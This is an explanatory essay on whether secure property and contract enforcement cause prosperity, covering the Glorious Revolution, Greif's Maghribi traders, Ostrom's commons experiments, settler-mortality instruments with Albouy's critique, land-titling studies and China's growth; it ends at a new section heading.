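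North and Weingast argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the 1688 settlement let the government make believable promises to respect property. PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* summarises their premise that the same rule has different economic effects depending on whether a ruler can easily revise it. The Stuart kings could cut interest payments or refuse to repay their debts, so they found it hard to borrow. After 1688, the government needed a new act of Parliament to change the terms of a loan. Its debt rose from about 5 per cent of national income to 40 per cent in less than a decade.

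England was also at war with France for most of that decade, so its government had much more reason to borrow. The rise in debt shows that people were willing to lend, but not that the constitution persuaded them. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that interest rates on the government's debt stayed high and unstable for decades after the Revolution, and moved with wars. David Stasavage found that the government's credit depended on which party held power, and was better under the Whigs, who had closer ties to its creditors. If a constitution protects lenders because the king, the Lords or the Commons can each block a default, a change of party should matter less than Stasavage found.

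The evidence on private property is even less favourable. Gregory Clark examined returns on land and capital from the sixteenth century to the nineteenth and found no sign that the revolution of 1688 made owners feel safer. This fits the view of historians, reported by Faundez, that English property was already secure.

Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, considers whether the settlement changed the course of politics or only summed up earlier changes. Patrick O'Brien, for example, dates the growth of England's power to tax to the civil wars of the 1640s. Hough and Grier, in *England*, say the 1989 article did not explain the Revolution itself, which they trace to an alliance between merchants and the navy that developed after 1600.

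The events of 1688 are a reasonable example of two factions combining to limit a king, but not of a constitution suddenly making private property safe. Parliament's control of borrowing probably helped the state raise money over time.

### Can anyone test the theory?

North, Wallis and Weingast say their historical cases illustrate the framework but do not test it. They did not attempt a statistical analysis because there was no straightforward measure of open or limited access.

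A lord's rent from peace is particularly hard to measure because it depends on what the lord would have gained by fighting, which nobody observes while the peace lasts. An explanation that simply assumes rents were large enough whenever there was peace, and too small whenever there was war, would fit any history.

James Robinson suggested a way to test part of the theory. If privileges depend on personal ties to a ruler, unexpected news about the ruler should change the value of businesses more in a limited access order than in an open one. Raymond Fisman had already found that news about President Suharto's health strongly affected share prices in Indonesia. This supports the claim that personal connections were valuable there, but not that they kept the peace.

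In 2013, North, Wallis, Weingast and Steven Webb published a volume of case studies applying the framework to more countries, including Bangladesh, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mexico. In *Governance and Violence*, a background paper for the World Bank's 2017 *World Development Report*, Wallis (2017) asks why developing countries seem so prone to shocks and reversals. One answer from the framework is that a shock, such as a fall in the price of an export, can shrink one faction's rents and upset the bargain that kept it from fighting. To use this answer, a government has to work out which privileges keep armed groups peaceful and which only enrich their holders, and it can't learn that in advance from the case studies.

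## Does exchange need an enforcer above the players?

A corrupt bailiff matters only if the farmers need a court. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people do need an enforcer, writing in *Leviathan* (1651) that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Buchanan agreed about large communities, and North came to agree about long-term contracts between strangers. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009, and the economist Peter Leeson argue that people can often police one another.

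The two sides largely agree that two neighbouring farmers can stay honest without a court if they are likely enough to meet again. They disagree about larger groups of traders. If Hobbes is right, trade should spread beyond acquaintances only where somebody can seize goods or jail people, and it should shrink when that power weakens. Ostrom and Leeson's view implies that traders will find ways to spread news about cheats and shut them out, and that a court will often add little.

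Leeson also points out that a government can cost more than the benefits it brings. The Nuer people of southern Sudan in the 1930s nearly all herded cattle, so they had little to trade with one another, and their elders could settle quarrels. But the Nuer are an easy case for Leeson, because they gave up little by doing without a state. Merchants who sent valuable cargoes overseas had far more to lose.

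### A merchant's agent and a good name

In the eleventh century, a group of Jewish traders from the Maghreb, the part of North Africa west of Egypt, shipped goods around the Muslim Mediterranean. Hundreds of their letters survive because a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo, stored old papers that might mention God. A merchant in Fustat might send pepper to an agent in Sicily, who could sell it and lie about the price. In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) argues that agents stayed honest mainly because merchants would not hire someone who had cheated another member of the group.

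Greif argues that even a merchant who had lost nothing would join such a boycott, because a known cheat has less to lose and is therefore more likely to cheat again. Suppose an agent can gain 18 coins by stealing a cargo, and has a nine in ten chance of being able to work again after each voyage. An agent with a good reputation will always find some merchant to work for, so he can expect nine more voyages. A bonus of 2 coins a voyage would then bring him 18 coins in total, which is enough to keep him honest.

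If a merchant hires a known cheat, the cheat still can't expect work from anyone else. If half of all partnerships end after each voyage for unrelated reasons, such as bankruptcy, the cheat can expect only about 0.8 more voyages and would need a bonus of 22 coins to stay honest. Merchants therefore avoid cheats out of self-interest, as long as they expect other merchants to do the same.

One of Greif's examples is Abūn ben Sadaqa, a Jerusalem trader accused of embezzling another Maghribi's money. Abūn complained in a letter that "no one has been repudiated as much as I have been", and later that nobody would do business with him. Another trader, Khallūf ben Mūsā, sold an associate's pepper cheaply, then got a better price for his own and shared the gain, although no law required it.

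The Cambridge economists Edwards and Ogilvie reject this reading in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*. They say that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition at work, and that the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with agents. They accept that networks of trusted associates helped some traders. In their view, Abūn's accusers went to a court of law, and Khallūf was trying to end a partnership smoothly before the lawsuit that dissolved it. Greif replies that the word translated as "court" in Abūn's letter is *majlis*, which means any place where people gather, and that Khallūf's lawsuit came twelve years later.

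In the most revealing case, Ya'qūb ibn 'Allān, in Fustat, appealed to a court several times against his agent Yaḥyā in Tunisia but did not get his money. He then threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yaḥyā had done. Meanwhile, people who owed Yaḥyā money stopped paying him. The court could not make Yaḥyā pay, but it gave Ya'qūb's complaint an official hearing. Greif accepts that courts gave complaints such hearings and settled some debts.

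Greif also compares the Maghribis with the merchants of Genoa, who in his view relied more on law. About 71 per cent of the Maghribi traders who appear repeatedly in his sample worked both as merchants and as agents, compared with 21 per cent in Genoa. This fits his theory, because a merchant who also works as an agent has goods abroad and money owed to him there, which others can withhold. He also finds that only 2 per cent of the Maghribis' agents were Muslims, whereas non-Genoese handled at least 18 per cent of what Genoa sent abroad through agents. These two figures are not fully comparable, because the Genoese figure counts all outsiders and the Maghribi figure counts only Muslims.

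Greif's *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) reports that legal activity of any kind takes up less than 1 per cent of the documents' content. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that the surviving papers can't show how much the courts mattered. This is a fair objection, because most of the papers are business letters, where merchants had little reason to record lawsuits. Greif is more convincing on the individual letters, which show people punishing someone over a dispute they had no part in. But these traders knew one another's families, and their towns also had courts. Greif himself says that European arrangements, which relied more on law, led to trade between strangers.

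### A judge without a bailiff

Letters can't keep everyone informed in a market with thousands of traders. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast 1990) models a market in which everyone cheats because nobody meets the same partner twice or knows how a partner behaved in earlier trades. It then adds a judge who has no power to seize anything.

Before a deal, each trader can pay the judge to find out whether the partner has ignored an earlier judgment. A trader who paid for this inquiry and was then cheated can complain to the judge, who investigates and awards damages. Nobody can force the cheat to pay, but the judge records the refusal, and other traders then stop dealing honestly with the cheat.

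One of their examples shows how much temptation the system can withstand. Honest trade earns each side 1 coin, while cheating an honest partner earns 7. An inquiry costs a third of a coin and a complaint costs 3. Half of what a cheat gives up to pay damages is wasted, as might happen if he had to sell land in a hurry. Suppose each trader has a nine in ten chance of trading again, and the judge sets damages that cost the cheat 6 coins, 3 of which reach the victim.

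Cheating earns 6 coins more than honesty, and the damages equal that gain. The victim recovers the 3 coins spent on complaining, which is just enough to make complaining worthwhile. A cheat who refuses to pay saves 6 coins but loses future trade. Each honest deal is worth two thirds of a coin after the inquiry fee, and the cheat could expect nine more deals, worth 6 coins, so refusing gains nothing. If the chance of trading again fell to eight in ten, the cheat would expect only four more deals, worth 2.7 coins, and would refuse.

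Traders might prefer to save the inquiry fee and let others do the checking. The judge prevents this by hearing complaints only from traders who made an inquiry, so anyone who skips it has no recourse if cheated. In the model nobody cheats, so the fee is the traders' only cost. But the judge could threaten to damage an honest trader's reputation unless the trader paid a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some such threats, because the judge earns fees only while traders trust the records.

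The model was inspired by the fairs of Champagne, where Flemish cloth sellers met Italian spice merchants in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, and by the "law merchant", a body of commercial custom that merchants supposedly developed and enforced among themselves. Historians have attacked this picture. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, calls it a myth and argues that merchants had little need for a specialised law. Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015), a reprint of a column by Ogilvie, says that the fairs had no private judges.

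Merchants at the Champagne fairs had plenty of public courts. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, describe four levels of courts under the counts of Champagne, as well as town and church courts. From the 1170s the counts also appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods and fine or jail people. The counts' power helped to build the fairs, and they had good reason to protect merchants because the fairs brought in a great deal of money. The French crown took over Champagne in 1285. The yearly tax yield of five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 1,760 around 1310, and Edwards and Ogilvie blame changes in official policy.

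The history refutes the claim that these merchants did without a state, but the model still explains how a judgment can matter where no officer can enforce it, whoever employs the judge. A count used force within his own territory, but his officers could not arrest a merchant who had gone home to Italy, so beyond his territory he relied on the threat of exclusion. When Piacenzans kidnapped and robbed some Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants from the fairs until the victims received compensation. Milgrom and colleagues had also allowed that the judge might be a local official.

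### Prisons large and small

Prisoners can't sue over a drug debt and can't leave, so prisons offer a hard test of self-policing. The political economist David Skarbek has compared how inmates keep order in different countries. In California before the 1960s, inmates followed an unwritten "convict code" against lying, stealing and failing to pay debts. No organisation enforced the code. An inmate who broke it lost the support of others, and any of them might gossip about him, shun him or attack him.

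California had a few thousand prisoners in the 1940s and more than 170,000 in 2006, an average of 5,200 per prison. Inmates also moved between prisons, so their reputations often didn't follow them. Violence rose, and prisoners formed gangs for protection. Gangs now require every inmate to affiliate with a group, usually of his own race, and the group is responsible for its members' debts. If a member can't pay, the gang may pay for him, make him work off the debt, or beat him until the creditors are satisfied. A lender therefore needs to know only the reputation of the borrower's gang.

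Prison gang leaders keep order to protect their profits. When a fight breaks out, officials lock down whole cell blocks, which stops the drug trade.

Prisons in England and Wales held an average of 710 inmates each in 2015, and gangs there are unimportant or absent. In *Why We Have Prison Gangs*, an interview in Asterisk, Skarbek describes finding something like the old convict code in South Carolina's smaller prison system. How officials run prisons also matters. Scandinavian officials run small prisons well, so inmates have less to organise. In parts of Brazil and Bolivia, officials provide so little that inmates govern much of prison life themselves.

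Skarbek chose these cases to illustrate his theory, and California's prisons changed in other ways as they grew, such as becoming more diverse. Still, the pattern partly supports Hobbes, since the inmates of large prisons turned to organised force. It doesn't support the need for a single sovereign, because several gangs share a prison and they are players as well as enforcers.

### Fishers and irrigators

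Ostrom studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation canals, that anyone with access can use and that overuse can ruin. Many economists expected users to destroy them unless a government or a private owner took control. Ostrom's group screened more than 500 case studies and found many communities that had managed these resources themselves. Of 25 irrigation systems run by farmers, 18 performed well, a higher share than among government-run systems. This doesn't prove that farmers manage better, because governments may have taken on the more difficult systems.

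Ostrom first looked for particular rules that successful communities shared, but the rules varied too much. In 1990 she proposed eight broader "design principles" instead. In their later, revised form they are:

- Users know who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people who gain more contribute more.
- Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
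- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government respects the users' right to make their own rules.
- Where a resource is part of a larger system, users organise in several layers.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed about 100 studies that had assessed the principles. Roughly two thirds of the studies found that lasting systems had most of the principles and that failed ones lacked them. Some critics thought successful communities were more flexible than the principles implied. Communities may also stop monitoring and holding meetings because the resource is already in trouble, so the association doesn't show whether abandoning the principles led to the failure or followed from it.

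Ostrom's group never found users who answered one offence by ending cooperation for good, as the two farmers threatened to do. Real users often make mistakes or have a bad year, and a small first fine lets them return to good standing. But the principle about government matters to the argument with Hobbes, because many of these communities had a state that could have overruled them or defended them against outsiders. They therefore show that users can do much of their own policing, but not that they need no state.

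### Talking and fining in the laboratory

Experimenters can change one rule at a time. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested Hobbes's claim on groups of eight people. Each player divided tokens between a safe market, which paid 5 per token, and a shared market, which paid 23 per token minus a quarter of the number of tokens the group put there.

The group gains most when it puts 36 tokens in the shared market. Each token then returns 14, which is 9 more than in the safe market, for a total gain of 324. But a player who adds another token keeps most of what it earns, while the other players bear most of the resulting fall in returns. Selfish players should therefore keep adding tokens until there are 64, when each returns 7 and the group gains only 128, about 40 per cent of the best result. The table shows what groups achieved when each player had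 25 tokens.

| What players could do | Percentage of the best gain | After the cost of fining |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21 | 21 |
| Fine one another but not talk | 37 | 9 |
| Talk once but not fine | 55 | 55 |
| Talk once, then choose to have fines | 93 | 90 |

Unenforceable promises more than doubled the gain, which Hobbes would not have expected. Fines without discussion mostly wasted money. The last row calls for more caution, because groups that agreed to have fines may already have been better at cooperating. Players chose whom to fine, but the experimenters enforced the fines by deducting them, so nobody could refuse to pay.

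Talk works less well when each player can do more damage. Mestelman et al. (2014) report in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* that groups who could talk came close to the best possible return when players had few tokens, but reached only about 60 per cent of it when they had more.

In later experiments, too, talking worked better than penalties. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a study in which Ostrom and others had people harvest tokens on a screen in real time. Talking had lasting benefits, while costly fines did not improve the harvest. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports that letting players punish one another did not raise cooperation or yields, whether or not they could talk. Researchers have since tried similar designs with AI agents.

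Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) got a more favourable result for fines by letting people choose their group. In each of 30 rounds, 84 students joined either a group with fines or a group without them. Everyone received 20 tokens and could put some into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. In the group with fines, members could then spend a token to take 3 from someone else, or to give someone 1.

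If all ten members of a group contribute everything, each gets 32 tokens. A member who contributes nothing while the rest contribute everything gets 48.8, or 16.8 more. If the others spend six tokens on punishment, that member loses 18 and ends up worse off than if they had contributed. But each punisher pays the full cost of the fines they impose, and everyone else benefits from them.

About a third of the students chose the group with penalties at first. By the end, nearly all had moved there and were contributing almost everything. The members had thirty rounds to recover the early cost of punishing. In shorter experiments, the fines often cost more than the extra cooperation is worth.

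Neither design let people steal. Erik Kimbrough, Vernon Smith and Bart Wilson (2008) set up three villages that could make and exchange goods, with one good available only from abroad. Some groups had a history of secure property, and others had a history in which nobody enforced property rights. The latter were worse at forming the personal ties they needed to specialise and trade over long distances. This supports Hobbes and North's later work, although the secure groups got their protection free and with no risk of bribery.

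Talk can reduce theft too. In another experiment, members of small groups divided their resources between producing and stealing. When they could send one another messages, most stole far less and most groups produced much more. It made little difference how easily they could tell who had stolen, which is hard to explain by reputation alone.

### When the players can manage alone

Exchange is harder to sustain in large groups mainly because it is harder to learn who has cheated and to exclude them. A cheap, trusted record can identify cheats to thousands of traders, even if the judge who keeps it has no power to enforce rulings. It fails to deter cheating if a cheat can return under a new name, or if one theft is worth more than future trade. Exclusion is easy for a merchant who can hire someone else, but it is nearly impossible in a prison, and in a village it may mean cutting off a neighbour's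 water.

Exclusion also does little against someone who doesn't want to trade. A boycott can ruin a dishonest agent, but it can't stop an armed raider from taking grain. The case for an enforcer who can use force is therefore strongest for protecting possessions, and weaker for enforcing promises between people who want to keep trading.

A decisive test would have to vary the number of traders, the quality of the records and the use of force separately. A large online marketplace could come close by showing all traders the same records of past conduct but guaranteeing refunds only in some randomly chosen categories of goods. Its power to seize sellers' deposits would back the guarantee. If strangers traded nearly as much without the guarantee, even for expensive goods and with the courts out of reach, Hobbes and the later North would be wrong that large-scale exchange needs an enforcer. If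 buyers went back to sellers they already knew, good records would not be enough to sustain trade between strangers.

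## Do secure property and enforceable contracts make societies richer?

The two farmers grow richer under a court by assumption, but real countries where owners feel safe from confiscation also tend to be richer. *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) used a score from 0 to 10 for how well a country protects investors from seizure by the government. Among 110 countries, differences in this score statistically explained 62 per cent of the variation in income per head, measured on a logarithmic scale. Buchanan, Hayek and North would all have expected a link like this, but it could also appear if countries got rich first and acquired good rules later.

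A court that costs each farmer 1 sack a year takes a tenth of a 10-sack harvest but only a fortieth of a 40-sack harvest, so rich societies can afford better courts. Something else, such as education, may also improve both the rules and the harvest, since people who can read are more productive and make better judges and clerks. And the experts who give the scores know which countries are rich, which may influence their ratings. All of this would make rules look more important than they are, although random errors in the crude scores would make them look less important.

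To get past these problems, economists look for something that changed the rules in some places for reasons unrelated to how rich those places would otherwise have become.

### Where the settlers died

Acemoglu and his co-authors argue that the death rates of Europeans in the colonies can help to predict how safe property is today. In their account, many Europeans settled where they could live safely, as in Australia and New Zealand, and demanded the protections they had at home. Where malaria and yellow fever killed them, as in the Congo, colonial powers tended to set up small governments designed to extract wealth. Local elites often took over these governments at independence and kept them as they were.

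Economists call a variable used this way an instrument. Among 64 former colonies, a place with twice the settler mortality of another scores, on average, about 0.42 points lower for protection today, and its income is about a third lower (0.40 on the logarithmic scale). If mortality affected income only through the rules, the 0.42-point difference in protection accounts for the whole difference in income. One point of protection then raises log income by about 0.94, which multiplies income by roughly 2.6. The simple correlation implies that a point multiplies income by only 1.7. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how crudely the scores measure protection.

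By this estimate, raising Nigeria's protection of property to Chile's level could increase Nigeria's income as much as sevenfold in the long run. Chile was more than 11 times as rich as Nigeria. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2000) estimated that institutions explain about three quarters of the income differences among former colonies.

The calculation fails if the old death rates affect today's incomes in some other way, most obviously through disease. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that malaria and yellow fever did little harm to most adults who had grown up with them. In Bengal and Madras, British troops died at rates of 70 to 170 per thousand a year, compared with 11 to 13 for local troops in the same army, which was slightly below the rate for British soldiers in Britain. When they allow for the share of people now living with malaria, the estimate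 falls from 0.94 to 0.69, which is still large. They think the lower figure is too low, because badly governed countries are worse at getting rid of malaria.

### Bishops, barracks and Mali

The historical records are thin, and Albouy (2012), in a comment on the original article, argues that they can't support the result. Only 28 of the 64 countries have a death rate of their own. For the other 36, the original article uses rates from countries judged to have similar diseases. French campaigns in western Mali supplied the rates for Mali, Niger, Angola and Uganda. Hong Kong's rate of 14.9 per thousand came from a British force fighting near Beijing, 1,200 miles away. British soldiers stationed in Hong Kong in the 1840s died at a rate of 285 per thousand.

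"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" bases its estimates of settler mortality in 16 Latin American countries on the deaths of 19 bishops. It multiplies the bishops' death rates by 4.25 to match the rate among French soldiers campaigning in Mexico.

Soldiers on campaign die of disease much more often than soldiers in barracks, because they have worse water, food and shelter. Albouy found that the mortality series uses campaign rates more often for countries that are now poor and have insecure property, while it uses a barracks rate for the United States. This pattern would produce a link between mortality and bad rules even if none existed.

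The table shows how Albouy's corrections for these problems change the estimated link between mortality and protection, the first step of the argument. It restates his estimates as the fall in the protection score when mortality doubles. An estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Data | Countries | Fall in protection score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
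| Original | 64 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Without rates borrowed from other countries | 28 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Original, allowing for campaign and labourer rates | 64 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Both changes | 28 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Both changes, with rates the authors later supplied | 34 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

With both changes, the fall shrinks further when Albouy allows for latitude or continent. The final estimate comes from dividing by the size of this fall, so if the true fall might be zero, the effect of rules on income might be almost anything. Albouy's corrected ranges for that effect are often infinite.

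Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) reply that Albouy discards almost 60 per cent of the sample, including all of Latin America, although much is known about European mortality there. They also say that he classifies campaigns inconsistently, and that modest corrections undermine his result. Auer (2007) had tried to avoid the poor records by predicting mortality from a geographical model of disease. This removes the need to rely on bishops' deaths, but it makes the argument depend more heavily on the assumption that geography has no effect of its own on income.

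The authors are right that ignoring Latin America is a serious drawback, even if it makes the data cleaner. But a death rate from Mali isn't evidence about Uganda. The series may still be roughly right, since few people doubt that West Africa was deadlier for Europeans than New Zealand, but it can't support an estimate as precise as 0.94.

### What else the settlers brought

Edward Glaeser, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer raised an objection in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004) that better records would not answer. Settlers brought laws, but also schooling and skills. Settler mortality predicts education today as well as it predicts secure property, so it can't show which of the two made some colonies rich. When the four economists used colonial history to compare them, education explained the colonies' wealth better than secure property did.

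Glaeser and his co-authors also objected to the scores. A dictator who chooses not to seize anything gets a high score for protection, though no rule stops him from starting tomorrow. The score then describes a policy, while Buchanan and North were interested in constraints. Glaeser and his co-authors think that many poor countries grew under dictators who chose sensible policies, and limited their rulers only after becoming richer and better educated. South Korea, their main example, was a dictatorship for much of its rapid growth. North Korea was also a dictatorship while it stagnated, so a difference in formal limits on rulers can't explain why the two economies first diverged.

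The two Koreas nonetheless had very different property rules, whoever chose them. The comparison is a much bigger problem for the view that growth requires a constitution than for the view that it requires letting owners keep what they produce.

In a later reply, Acemoglu, Francisco Gallego and Robinson used the places where Protestant missionaries had worked in the early twentieth century to isolate the effect of education. They found that institutions still mattered a great deal, and that a year of schooling raised incomes by about as much as it does in studies of individual workers. But missionaries also chose where to go, so this comparison depends on the same kind of assumption as the first.

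Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson won the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics for their work on how institutions form and affect prosperity, and the award revived these arguments. *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, relays a colleague's report that many economists doubt the article's data, the strength of its instrument and its choice of cases. The post also sensibly cautions that data that fit several theories do not show that any one of them is wrong.

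### A thieving ruler and a defaulting debtor

The work discussed so far treats good rules as a single package, but the farmers needed two rules, one against raiding and one for keeping promises. North likewise distinguished a contract theory of the state, in which the state helps people make deals, from a predatory theory, in which some people use the state to take from others. In *Unbundling Institutions*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2003) tried to measure the two kinds of rules separately.

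Acemoglu and Johnson measured contract enforcement mainly by the number of formal steps a creditor must complete in court to collect on a bounced cheque. Enforcement also differs greatly between countries in the time it takes. The World Bank estimated that enforcing a simple commercial debt took 495 days in the Dominican Republic and 50 in New Zealand. To measure protection from the state, Acemoglu and Johnson preferred a score for how tightly other institutions constrain the country's chief executive.

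Colonial history provides separate instruments for contract enforcement and secure property. Legal origin is the instrument for contract enforcement, since former British colonies inherited simpler court procedures than colonies with French law, although their rulers were no more constrained. Settler mortality is the instrument for secure property, since it predicted constraints on rulers but not court procedures.

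In the published version of *Unbundling Institutions* (2005), each extra point on the seven-point scale of constraints multiplies income by about 2.7. More formal courts have no clear effect on income, investment or total lending, but each extra point of formality is associated with a stock market smaller by about 16 per cent of national income.

The proposed explanation is that people can work around bad courts. Suppose a lender wants a return of 5 per cent and expects one borrower in ten to repay nothing. Charging every borrower about 17 per cent makes up for the loss. The lender can also ask for collateral, or lend only to people with a reputation to protect. No contract offers similar protection against a ruler, because the ruler controls the courts that would enforce it. Investors can still demand a higher return when the risk comes from a ruler, by building only mills that pay for themselves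 quickly, so the difference is one of degree. But a ruler who stands above the courts can't offer them collateral as a borrower can offer a lender.

For Buchanan, this suggests that constraining the state matters more than making it quick at collecting debts. The result is harder to reconcile with North's view that the lack of low-cost contract enforcement was a main reason for poverty. It fits better with the work of Greif, Ostrom and Leeson, who expect traders to find substitutes for courts. Stock markets are the exception, as North's theory would lead one to expect, because shareholders hand their money to managers they will never meet.

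This finding is uncertain, partly because it relies on the same settler mortality figures that Albouy criticised. It also doesn't prove that contract law has no effect, because the estimate is so imprecise that, by the usual standard, one more point of formality could go with an income anywhere from a third lower to two thirds higher. A bounced cheque is also a simple case, and complicated deals between firms may depend much more on good judges.

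*Further Unbundling Institutions* (Braunfels 2016), another study of former colonies, separated limits on a president from property rights. Political institutions had a strong effect on income, the evidence that property rights mattered was weaker, and contract institutions again showed no benefit.

### Titles, cornerstones and barbed wire

Studies inside a single country avoid many of these problems, because the people they compare share a history and a government. *Effects of land titling on the urban poor* (2015), a replication study, lists three reasons to expect benefits from a land title. Owners with a title should feel more secure and so invest more, they can offer the land as collateral for loans, and they can sell it more easily. The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto had particularly emphasized the loans.

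In 1981, squatters occupied a piece of land in a poor suburb of Buenos Aires. Three years later, a law took the land from its owners to give it to the squatters. Galiani and Schargrodsky (2010) explain in *Property Rights for the Poor* that some of the original owners accepted the government's compensation, while others contested it in Argentina's slow courts. Families whose plots had belonged to owners who accepted therefore got titles years before neighbours who had arrived at the same time and knew no more about who owned their plots.

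The researchers surveyed a few hundred of these households. Titles raised an index of housing quality by 37 per cent, and titled families had fewer members and kept their children in school longer. An earlier paper, *Effects of land titling on child health and education* (Schargrodsky and Galiani 2004), also found that children on titled plots were better nourished and repeated fewer school years. But titled families hardly borrowed more than untitled ones, and they earned no more from work. The study supports the first reason for expecting benefits and undermines de Soto's.

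In rural Benin, the government held lotteries to choose which villages would join a land programme. Residents of the chosen villages agreed on who held each parcel, and surveyors marked the corners with stones. In *Formalization without Certification?* (2018), Markus Goldstein and colleagues compared the chosen villages with those that lost the lottery, using a survey of nearly 3,000 households in about 290 villages. Households in the chosen villages were 23 to 43 per cent more likely, depending on the measure, to make long-term investments such as planting trees. Few had yet received a legal certificate, so most of the effect came from the stones and the public agreement. In Greif's terms, the programme changed what neighbours expected of one another.

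The survey was done too early to show whether the trees made anyone richer. It did find that women moved some of their work to land outside the village, which the programme had not marked and which they now had more reason to guard. Counting only investment on the marked parcels would miss this shift.

Richard Hornbeck's *Barbed Wire* (2010) covers a longer period. In much of the American plains, a farmer without a fence had no claim against a rancher whose cattle trampled the crop, and wooden fences were very expensive where there were few trees. Barbed wire made fences cheap from about 1880. Hornbeck compared counties with almost no woodland to counties with a little more, where wood had already been affordable. Over the next 20 years, the share of land that farmers had improved rose by 19 percentage points more in the counties with the least woodland, and crop productivity rose by 23 per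 cent more.

Hornbeck found that the gains from fencing were concentrated in crops that cattle damage, such as corn and wheat, and did not extend to hay, which is less at risk. This suggests that the gains came from protecting crops rather than from other uses of a fence, such as managing one's own animals. Property law already existed, and farmers benefited when they could enforce it.

### Better courts and who gets the credit

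Contract law is harder to test this way, because courts rarely improve at random in some parts of a country and not others. A 2005 bankruptcy reform in Brazil came fairly close to such an experiment. It gave lenders with collateral priority over the tax authorities in claims on a failed firm's assets. The law applied nationwide, but it made little difference where local courts had long backlogs. Jacopo Ponticelli and Leonardo Alencar (2016), in *Court Enforcement, Bank Loans, and Firm Investment*, compared manufacturing firms in different municipalities before and after the reform. Firms increased their secured borrowing, investment and output by more where courts were less congested.

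This shows that contract enforcement can affect real production, an effect that did not appear in the cross-country studies. Both results can be true, because a firm in a town with a quick court may grow by taking customers or credit from a firm in a town with a slow one, which would add little to Brazil's total income.

Something similar happened in India, which set up special tribunals in the 1990s to help banks recover large debts. Sujata Visaria found that borrowers repaid more reliably and that interest rates on new loans fell by one to two percentage points. But in a later study, Ulf von Lilienfeld-Toal, Dilip Mookherjee and Visaria found that credit moved from small borrowers to wealthy ones. Banks had limited money to lend, and the reform made firms with large assets more attractive customers. Better enforcement made more deals possible, but the borrowers with the least collateral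 lost out.

### China

China is the hardest case for the view that growth needs secure property and impartial courts. Its economy grew by an average of more than 9 per cent a year in the four decades after 1978, a rate that doubles output every eight years. The Communist Party controlled the courts throughout, and the constitution did not promise to protect lawful private property until 2004.

One explanation is that people gained much of the economic benefit of property without legal ownership. Under collective farming, a family in a team of 20 families kept only a twentieth of any extra sack it grew. From the late 1970s, officials let families farm their own plots and keep what they grew beyond a quota, so a family that had met its quota kept the whole sack. The economist Justin Yifu Lin estimated that this change accounts for about half the growth in crop output between 1978 and 1984.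 In North's terms, families had gained the right to use the land and keep much of the income from it, but not the right to sell or otherwise transfer it.

This fits the idea that incentives matter, but it doesn't explain why families trusted the officials not to take the sack back. One answer is that local governments kept part of the revenue from growth, which gave them the same reason for restraint as Olson's stationary bandit. Chong-En Bai, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song describe a system of "special deals" in which local leaders help favoured private firms get around bad national rules. Such deals are the opposite of Buchanan's generality and look more like the privileges that hold together a limited access order, except that many Chinese cities offered them at the same time, each to promote its own firms.

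In *Law, Finance, and Economic Growth in China* (2005), Franklin Allen, Jun Qian and Meijun Qian found that the fastest-growing private firms had little help from banks or courts and relied on reputation and personal relationships instead. This is what *Unbundling Institutions* would predict about contracts, but it also challenges the idea that private investors need strong legal protection from the state.

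Other explanations of China's growth give rules a smaller role. China was very poor in 1978, partly because of disastrous policies, so it could grow quickly by abandoning them and copying foreign technology. Its people were also healthier and better educated than those of most equally poor countries, which is consistent with the argument made by Glaeser and his co-authors.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Why Nations Fail* (2012) that an authoritarian state can produce rapid growth for a time by moving people and capital into industry, but will later block innovation that threatens those in power. Their evidence on former colonies concerns levels of income, and China's income per head is still far below that of the United States. China's growth has also slowed since about 2010, but a slowdown is to be expected in any country that catches up. Their prediction is also hard to disprove because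 it has no date. There would be strong reason to doubt the theory if China became as rich as the leading economies while its rulers could still seize property at will.

### What remains in dispute

There is strong evidence that secure possession encourages people to invest. Studies of squatters' houses, farmers' trees and corn fields all support this without relying on colonial death rates. It is much less certain how far secure possession explains why some countries are rich. Families on both sides of the boundary in Buenos Aires lived under the same government, so comparing them can't show the effect of limits on that government. Only comparisons between countries can show that, and their data are weak.

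The evidence on contracts supports a narrower claim, that better courts change who can borrow and on what terms, and help people trade shares with strangers. Nobody has convincingly shown that better courts make a whole country much richer, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule it out. Economists still disagree about whether education comes before good rules, and whether a ruler's self-interest can replace legal limits for more than a few decades.

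## Can the rules be kept out of the players' reach?

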